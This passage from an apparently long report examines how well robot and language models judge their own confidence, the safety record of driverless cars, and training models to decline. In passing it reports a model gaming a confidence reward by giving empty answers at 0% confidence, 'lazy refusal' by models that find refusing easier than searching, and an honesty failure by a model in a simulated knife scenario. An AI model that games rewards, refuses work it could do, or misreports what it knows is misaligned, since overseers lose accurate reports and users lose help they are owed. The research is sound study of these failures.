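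The late decline shows that confidence in the next movement is a limited guide to whether the whole task will succeed. After a bottle falls over, the robot may have no chance of placing it on a rack, but the model can still be 95% confident in its next arm movement. Averaging all the confidence figures up to that point in an attempt separated failures from successes better, but the averages stayed high even for attempts that nearly always failed.

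Zollo and Zemel sketched a stopping rule for a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its gripper was within a few inches of an object or touching one. In one attempt, confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. The rule could have stopped the robot before it touched the bottle. Another attempt began with low confidence, recovered and succeeded, so a rule based only on starting confidence would have stopped it unnecessarily.

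The rule would also have interrupted a different attempt in which confidence dipped during the grasp but the robot went on to succeed. Zollo and Zemel present these attempts as illustrations and did not measure how often the rule helps. The rule also requires knowing how far through the task the robot is, which they worked out afterwards from the length of each recording.

### Rephrasing the instruction and correcting each movement

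Zollo and Zemel tried two methods that need little extra computation to improve the figures without changing what the robot does. A VLA's confidence shifts with the wording of an instruction, so in the first method they had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction, replacing "pick up" with "grasp", for example, and averaged the VLA's confidence across them. The robot still carried out the original instruction.

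This cut OpenVLA's ECE by about 40% on the Object and Spatial tasks and by 24% on the Goal tasks. ECE fell by 7% for NORA and 3% for UniVLA, and rose very slightly for MolmoAct. OpenVLA's Brier scores improved much less than its ECE. On the Object tasks, its new score of 0.105 was about the same as it would have got by quoting the success rate, and on the Spatial and Goal tasks it still did worse than that.

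In the experiment, OpenVLA was also sensitive to wording. When the wording of an instruction changed, all six parts of its first arm movement stayed the same only 10% to 43% of the time, depending on the tasks. Most of the differences were small, and the command to open or close the gripper almost never changed.

The second method corrects each of the seven tokens separately. Some movements are much more common in the training data than others. The gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, for example, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare. ECE for one token could be up to twice that for another, but no token was consistently the best or worst. Zollo and Zemel fitted the corrections using the results of 100 trials, then tested them on the other 400. In some cases, ECE was almost 20% lower than with a single correction for the overall figure.

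Both methods mainly address calibration. An operator who wants to know which attempt to stop needs discrimination, and *CalVLA* measured that directly.

### Training OpenVLA on its own failures

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found that OpenVLA's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its failures from its successes on LIBERO-10, the group of tasks on which it was also worst calibrated. Over 100 test trials, of which OpenVLA completed 58, the AUROC was 0.45. Guessing would be expected to score 0.5, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to luck.

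Godwin then trained the model to be more confident when an attempt was going to succeed. The training data consisted of 11,378 pairs of moments, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt at the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. If c⁺ is the confidence in the successful attempt and c⁻ the confidence in the failed one, training minimises:

$$\left[\max\left(0,\; 0.2 - c^{+} + c^{-}\right)\right]^2$$

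The penalty is zero once confidence in the successful attempt is at least 20 percentage points higher than in the failed one. If confidence is 80% for the success and 70% for the failure, the penalty is 0.01, and training widens the gap.

AUROC rose to 0.74, averaged over two points in the attempt and three training runs. The training produced a signal where there had been none, but that signal would still put about one pair in four in the wrong order. Mean task success fell from 58% to 55%, a drop small enough to be chance. The three runs completed 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test trials.

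A real loss would not be surprising, though. OpenVLA's confidence and its choice of movement come from the same probabilities, so changing one can change the other. The training also labels whole attempts rather than individual movements, so if a robot reaches for a cup correctly but drops it later, the method could lower its confidence in the correct reach.

Godwin compared this retraining with leaving OpenVLA unchanged and training small separate programs to predict failure from its internal activity. The simplest program reached an AUROC of 0.64 on the test trials without any loss of skill. The retrained model scored about 0.10 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.20, so it isn't clear from these trials which is better. On an earlier set of 50 trials, the simple program scored higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.63 for the retrained model.

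Given those results, the separate program is the safer choice for someone who already has a robot that works well. In either case, Godwin did not test whether stopping the robot prevented any damage or set a confidence level at which it should stop, so what matters most for safety is still unknown.

### Confidence on a real robot arm

Many newer VLAs generate a continuous path for the arm, so they have no token probabilities from which to estimate confidence. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates their confidence by measuring how familiar the robot's situation is, using a small add-on trained only on successful demonstrations.

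Each moment in the demonstrations gets a random string of +1s and −1s, and the add-on learns to predict that string from the VLA's internal activity. If a situation appears n times with n different strings, the best prediction is their average, and the expected square of each number in that average is 1/n. A situation that appears 100 times gives about 0.01, and one that appears once gives 1, so a large output means the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

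The add-on also accounts for how many steps have passed, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something. A final step uses a few labelled successes and failures to turn the familiarity score into a probability of success.

In simulation, this worked well. Huang and colleagues tested it on π0.5, one of the newer kind of VLA, and compared it with quoting the model's past success rate:

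| | Familiarity method | Past success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.068 | 0.094 |
| AUROC for failures | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The past success rate has the better ECE but, like System A in the earlier example, can't identify a single failure. The familiarity method is much better at picking out attempts that will fail. When Huang and colleagues simulated a brief handover to an expert program in the 10% of attempts with the most worrying scores, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Random handovers in 9% of attempts raised it only to 89.7%. However, they picked the attempts by looking at complete recordings, which a working robot could not do.

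They also tried altered versions of LIBERO, with different lighting, camera positions, objects and layouts. The scores were still good on average, but only after they refitted the final step with labelled trials from the altered tasks. No such trials would exist for unexpected conditions. Even after refitting, π0.5 had a few very confident failures when the lighting or the meaning of the instruction changed.

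Huang and colleagues then ran 151 trials on a physical arm and concluded that the signal stayed informative, but the Brier scores give little support for that. The last column below shows the score from always predicting each task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | Familiarity method | Quoting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
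| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The method did not beat the simpler approach on any of the three tasks. The comparison slightly favours the simpler approach because its success rates come from the same trials. That could explain the tiny difference on the duck task, but not the differences on the other two. A rough guess of 90% on every cup trial would have scored 0.042, and guessing 50% on every towel trial would have scored 0.250 whatever the robot did.

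Scores get worse from the cup to the towel, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the method reflects task difficulty. But the simple approach gets worse in the same way, because outcomes are harder to predict when success and failure are closer to equally likely. Still, about 50 trials per task are too few to show that the method fails on real robots. It may rank attempts usefully, and an AUROC for the physical trials would help settle that.

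### How much of the evidence comes from simulation

Physical trials make up a small share of the evidence on confidence, and most of the physical trials in this area measure something else.

| Source | Simulated | Physical | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhamidipaty and colleagues | All | None | Conduct with a robot compared with text |
| Zollo and Zemel | 11,000 trials | None | Confidence against success |
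| Godwin | All | None | Ranking of failures |
| Huang and colleagues | Most | 151 trials | Confidence against success |
| RoboHarm | None | 300 trials | Obedience to harmful orders |
| Kezin and colleagues | All | None | Unprompted use of force |
| RoboRisk | 92 tasks | 13 tasks | Several kinds of harm |

Researchers use simulation partly because measuring calibration reliably takes hundreds of attempts for each group of tasks, and some of those attempts have to fail. Godwin points out that failures on a physical robot can be expensive to collect and may damage equipment or endanger someone. A simulator can also repeat exactly the same starting position, which lets researchers compare two methods fairly.

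Simulated results could make VLAs look better than they are. Zollo and Zemel list what their simulator leaves out, including sensor noise, delays, broken hardware and unexpected events in an open environment. The robots also worked mostly on tasks like those they were trained on, where confidence should be most reliable, so poor results here are a bad sign for less familiar tasks.

For the Claude models, the bias could be in the opposite direction. A simulated toddler may be harder to recognise than a real one. If so, some of the mistakes in the knife scenario would disappear in a real kitchen. Running the same scenario with a physical robot, a realistic doll and a blunt knife would test this. The honesty failure depends less on graphics quality, since Fable 5.1 already knew or suspected where it had been.

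## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless cars have operated far more outside simulators than household robots have, and their record is the largest real-world test of a narrow system in a physical role. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, and they crashed much less often than human drivers on similar streets. But they have failed repeatedly in unusual conditions, such as roadworks. Earlier accidents with other companies' cars show that such failures can injure or kill people.

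### The case for reassurance

Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes per million miles whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, that comes to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

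Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, using a method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal. They divide the number of crashes Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, by the miles its cars drove. For human drivers, they use police crash records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

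The human injury rate also includes an upward correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be large, at 74%.

Another choice is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashed once in 100 miles would have the same record as either driver, but would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

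The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports, its researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

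The IIHS analysis still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody else can calculate how often their cars crash. The good record therefore applies to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general.

Some of it may also be due to effective self-monitoring. Waymo's cars can ask a person at a remote centre for help with a confusing scene, which is a form of deferring. The statistics reflect the cars' performance with that help.

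### What the average leaves out

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, one would expect three or four deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. This estimate is rough, since the national figure includes freeways and country roads, but it is small enough that one or two deaths could completely change the comparison.

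Failures that haven't happened yet are even harder to rule out. If a dangerous error has never occurred in 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. At that rate, cars driving all the miles Americans drive in a year would make the error about 35,000 times.

The comparison also provides little evidence about conditions the cars rarely meet. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. The cars also use only roads mapped in advance, a limit that analysts have raised (Quartz, 2026). Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, so the average may not reflect how the current version performs.

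The comparison counts a crash only if the Waymo car touches something, so it would miss some harm. If the car blocks a lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves that collision out, as police data usually would for a human driver. It does include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48%, compared with 96% for vehicles colliding at intersections. Unnecessary stops could be part of the reason, but the figures can't confirm this because they don't separate crashes by cause.

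### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's most serious failures of 2026 happened on freeways, which the comparison does not cover. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* instead describes three entries on separate occasions. Another Waymo tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

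California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country, its second freeway pause of the year. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

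Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One dealt with closed freeway lanes, and the other with cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

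Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars for this kind of mistake in June, after some of them drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Any changes the company made between June and November did not fix the problem.

These failures could have happened because the car misread the scene, misjudged its own certainty, or had no safe response. In the construction closures, misreading the scene seems the most likely first mistake. But Waymo says the fault included continuing to drive in the closed lane, so the cars did not reliably stop once they were among the cones. They may have remained confident that the lane was open. They may also have had no safe way out, because stopping on a freeway and merging back into fast traffic are both dangerous.

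The highway patrol incident looks more like a failure to understand what another driver was doing. In a traffic break, an officer drives slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind. A driving system could detect the patrol car perfectly but treat it as an ordinary slow vehicle and try to overtake. In the hand-signal incidents, the cars apparently stopped but moved off too soon, so the software probably misjudged when it was safe to go. These are inferences from the cars' behaviour, which doesn't by itself show how confident the software was.

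### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee at the wheel to supervise. Federal investigators reconstructed almost moment by moment what the software registered.

In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

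Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore kept treating her as something that had only just appeared, although she had been moving steadily towards the car's lane. The car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected her. At that speed, hard braking could have stopped it in about 28 metres.

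The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms were causing unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. The software sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving.

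All three faults contributed to this death. The software misread the scene, and the one-second delay removed its last chance to respond safely. The changing labels were evidence that it could not identify what was ahead, but Uber had given it no rule for slowing down when that happened. Better self-monitoring could have helped even without better recognition, since a car can avoid an object without identifying it.

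The person supervising the car had been watching a programme on her phone. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. The human backup failed at the same time as the machine, as the last premise of the argument about overconfident machines predicts.

### The 2023 dragging in San Francisco

A car can also cause harm during a manoeuvre that designers normally consider safe. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, and she ended up underneath it. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

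Cruise explained the error in a recall notice to NHTSA the following month. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic, which might have been sensible after an ordinary side impact. The recall covered 950 cars, and the new software would keep a car where it was after a similar collision. California's DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

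The main fault here was that the car misread the scene. It had already stopped, and it could have responded safely by staying there. Instead, it acted on its mistaken interpretation of the crash without first checking for a person underneath. If it had treated that interpretation as doubtful, it could have waited for someone to look through its cameras. Pulling over is a useful fallback only if the car has correctly judged what went wrong.

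### Can Tesla's system tell when its cameras are impaired?

NHTSA is investigating a more direct failure of self-monitoring in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to watch the road and step in when necessary. It uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could not see clearly and warn the driver.

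The regulator opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but it isn't a final ruling that the vehicles are defective.

By then the inquiry covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

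Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detection software and the update, and is reviewing six more incidents. It also believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of gaps in the company's records.

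The latest published step appears to be a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. The circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known the system was impaired or that they had to take over. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any tests of how the changes affected drivers.

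It also asked what confidence level triggers an alert and how often the detector is right or wrong. A more sensitive detector catches more real problems but also gives more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are dangerously impaired for one minute in every 10,000. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes, but also raises an alert in 1% of the others, would give about 111 false alerts for each real one. Many drivers would start to ignore the alerts.

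In these crashes, the system misread the road and didn't recognise in time that it was doing so. The same glare or dust can hide a car from the cameras and make the loss of vision hard to detect, the kind of shared failure that Amodei and colleagues warned about in 2016. An alert just before impact isn't a safe handover, because the driver has no time to react. The nine crashes don't show how often this happens or whether people driving unaided in the same glare would do better. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage, which would help estimate a rate.

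### A good average with repeated exceptions

A low overall crash rate can hide a recurring failure in unusual conditions, because those conditions make up so little of the driving. If each of the 11 closed-lane entries that Hale counts had injured someone, Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. If all 11 had caused serious injury or death, its advantage in crashes of that severity would fall from 95% to about 76%. Waymo would still have a much better record than human drivers, although road workers would have suffered much of the harm.

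There is still a case for the cars on the streets where Waymo has measured their performance. The best estimate is that they have had about 840 fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. But that figure is much weaker support for sending the cars onto new kinds of road. California's order treats the two cases differently, keeping Waymo off freeways but letting its service continue on city streets.

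The record of driverless cars is less reassuring about general-purpose robots. Waymo's cars all do the same job on roads the company has mapped, and researchers can compare them with human drivers by counting injuries per mile. A household robot might cook, lift a patient and carry laundry on the same day. These jobs have no common unit like the mile, and there are few good records of how often people injure someone while doing them.

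Experience would also build up slowly for each job. A thousand home robots working eight hours a day would take about a year to reach three million hours. If nobody got hurt, that would be good evidence that the overall injury rate was below one per million hours. But if the robots divided their time equally among 100 jobs, each job would have only about 30,000 hours, which could rule out only injury rates above about one per 10,000 hours.

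The failures of driverless cars may only partly carry over to other robots. Many robots are slower than cars and can stop without blocking traffic, so a robot that detects trouble late may still have time to put down what it is carrying. But a robot supporting a patient halfway out of bed cannot stop as easily.

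## Can a model be trained to judge itself better?

Training can make a language model much better at judging itself on questions like those in its training data, but part of the improvement disappears on unfamiliar ones. Developers can correct the model's confidence figures after training, reward accurate confidence during training, or reward the model for declining when it is unsure. Nearly all the evidence comes from written questions, although Godwin's *CalVLA* tested a related kind of training on a simulated robot.

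### Correcting the figures afterwards

The cheapest method leaves the model alone and changes only its numbers. A developer collects some tasks for which both the model's stated confidence and the outcome are available, then fits a simple curve that converts stated confidence into observed success. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three standard curves. One of them, Platt scaling, has this form:

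$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here c is the stated confidence, ĉ is the corrected confidence, and the developer chooses a and b to fit the outcomes. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of the tasks where it states 90% confidence, and on 80% of those where it states 99%. The best fit is a = 0.41 and b = −0.49. The curve then corrects a stated 95% to 67%.

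Adjusting confidence scores without changing their order can improve calibration but not discrimination. Platt scaling keeps the order whenever *a* is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in the same paper. A negative *a* would reverse the order, which would help only if the model were usually more confident when it was wrong.

In an extreme case, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling, a similar method with one adjustable number, to a badly overconfident model answering medical questions. The fitted curve compressed the model's stated confidence from a range of 50% to 100% into one of about 50% to 62%. A stated 90% would become about 51%, and 99% about 52%. The corrected figures were closer to the model's actual accuracy, but they ranked its answers in the same order, so the model made just as many errors for any given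 number of questions answered.

A low calibration error after correction is weak evidence of self-knowledge. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), nearly every confidence measure had a low error after correction, including some that had scored wrong answers higher than right ones. The low error came from the correction curve, which was fitted to labelled outcomes and so reflected how often the model succeeded.

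The correction also depends on the conditions in which the developer collected those outcomes, and *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) warns that it can get worse when conditions change. If the model above outputs 95% confidence on harder tasks but succeeds on only 30% of them, the curve will still convert 95% to 67%. Improving the ranking requires either a correction that uses more than the single confidence figure or a change to the model itself.

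### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their model writes its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence figure q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

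$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, it earns 0.91 when it is right (1 − 0.3²) and −0.49 when it is wrong (0 − 0.7²), which averages 0.49. Any other figure earns less:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
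| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The points for correctness are essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the confidence penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. This is perfectly calibrated, since those answers are always wrong. A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even with a point for correctness, because it has no upper limit. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence scores −0.31 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with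 0% confidence scores 0. In a small guessing game designed to be very uncertain, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time. A model trained with the squared penalty kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on questions of the same type with both paragraphs included, and on six other sets of questions.

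| Test and training | Right answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, ordinary reward | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Same type, confidence rewarded | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Other six, before training | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Other six, ordinary reward | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Other six, confidence rewarded | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Unlike a fitted curve, this training improved discrimination as well as calibration, and it barely reduced accuracy. The improvement in discrimination carried over almost completely to the other tests, but the improvement in calibration carried over much less. The average calibration gap on those tests was 21 points, which would be serious in a physical role. The gap varied a lot from test to test. It was only 6 points on a set of trivia questions, but 34 on SimpleQA, where the model was right just 12% of the time.

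Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts before giving a figure reduced its ECE on questions of the training type only from 0.37 to 0.34. The benefit also varies by model. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the confidence reward reduced ECE from 0.36 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Later versions of the method

The reward doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt on a 14-billion-parameter model. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The same paper also reports an ECE of 0.03 with a different method, which trained the model on examples whose confidence figures came from its own internal activity.

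One possible reason is that this kind of training can only reinforce figures the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that always writes 90% or more never gets the higher reward that 40% would earn on a hard question.

Several papers change the reward itself. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools such as web search, points out that a right answer given with 0% confidence earns the same reward as a wrong one given with 0%. It tests cutting the penalty to a third, so that every right answer earns more than any wrong one. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards calculated across many questions, and reports that with these in place, removing the squared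 penalty made little difference or even helped. The exact formula may therefore matter less than rewarding confidence in some way.

### Teaching a model to decline

A model can also learn to decline without stating its confidence as a number. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two well-known methods. In R-Tuning, developers have a model answer the training questions, then teach it to add "I am sure" where it was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, giving the model 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

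*TIAR* (2026) shows that under TruthRL's basic scheme, where declining earns 0, a model gets a higher expected reward by declining only when its chance of being right is below 50%. That threshold is far too low for a robot whose failures do much more harm than its successes do good.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to take the required accuracy from the user's instructions. An earlier team had tried this with the penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues proposed, but the model behaved much the same at every accuracy target. The paper traces the failure to a routine step in the training method. For each question, the method compares several attempts by subtracting their average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the spread (the standard deviation).

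Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is 0 and the spread is 1, so right attempts end up with +1 and wrong ones with −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the spread is 5, but the final values are the same. Dividing by the spread erases the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Without the division, the values in the severe case would be +5 and −5. He and colleagues removed the division and, to keep training stable, gradually scaled down the largest rewards and penalties.

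The small model then declined more questions when the user asked for higher accuracy, across eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered improved from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

Per 100 questions, the model gave about 55 right answers and 26 wrong ones at the low target, and about 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. By declining more often, it avoided 16 errors but gave up 14 right answers. The benefit is tiny if an error does only as much harm as a right answer does good, but the trade is clearly worthwhile if an error does nine times as much harm.

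The method worked badly on hard factual questions. On a version of SimpleQA, He and colleagues' larger model was right about 8% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it made fewer errors because it answered less often. But it had barely learned which questions to decline, since the answers it gave were right only about 9% of the time, judging by how far it fell short of its targets.

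Training can also make a model refuse too readily. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) warns of "lazy refusal" in models that search for information, because refusing is much easier than completing a search with many steps. Its training method reduces the reward for refusing when refusals become too common. Damani and colleagues point out that a model may never learn to answer hard questions if it stops attempting them. A robot with the same habit could abandon any difficult lift, including those it could have learned to complete safely.

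*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) is closer to what a physical role requires. It lets a model stop at any point in its reasoning and use a fallback, such as handing over the question. The developer sets the reward for stopping, and a higher reward makes the model stop more often. A robot would need a similar option during a movement, with a reward that reflects how safe it is to stop at that moment.

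### What a model learns about its own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from these methods. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made their predictions before answering and answered without writing out any reasoning, so each question tested only what a model could answer straight away.

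Yax and colleagues measured accuracy on a question as the probability that a model gave to the right option. They also measured consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i$$

M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option i. A score of 1 means that the model would pick the same option every time, and 0 means that it favours none of them. In this example, the first of four options is the right one:

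| Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, even though the first is almost always right and the second is almost always wrong.

The researchers copied each model and added a simple component that predicts the original model's accuracy from the copy's internal activity. They trained the copy and the component to reduce the squared gap between predicted and actual accuracy. The copy could no longer answer questions and could only predict the original's accuracy. They tested it on topics excluded from the training data, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

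Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model and every set of questions. Some of the increase may not come from the training, because the researchers also switched from asking for the prediction in words to reading it from the models' internal activity.

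The forecasts tracked accuracy more closely than consistency only on questions close to the training data. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts for a new type of arithmetic question, very similar to those it had practised, correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On many of the medical questions, the model reliably picked the same wrong option, so its accuracy was near zero, but it never forecast less than 25%, the level of pure guessing.

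Yax and colleagues tested every forecaster on all the sets of questions to check whether distance from the training data was responsible. Forecasts from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, forecasts tracked accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less like the training data. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and learned their accuracy on particular kinds of question later.

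The researchers compare the two signals to judging oneself from the inside and from the outside. A model can detect from its own activity how firmly it favours an answer to any question. To learn that it tends to be wrong about a topic, it needs a record of its results, as an outside observer would. It has no such record for a new topic, and a firmly held false belief can look exactly like a firmly held true one. Yax and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence in what they see also follows consistency more closely than accuracy.

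### Consistent errors in new surroundings

A machine that bases its confidence on the consistency of its answers will miss errors that it makes the same way every time. Suppose a car mistakes a closed lane behind unfamiliar barriers for an open one. Conflicting interpretations of the scene could prompt the car to slow down, but if it interprets the lane as open every time, its confidence will be high and it will drive in. Checking the same image again won't reveal the mistake.

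This matters most for physical roles in new surroundings, where a wrong movement can do immediate harm and the machine has no past results that could reveal a consistent error. A robot that keeps dropping one type of box in a familiar warehouse gives developers a record of failures to use for training, but it has no such record for a hospital on its first day there. Simulation or supervised practice could provide one, though only for situations the developers had thought to include.

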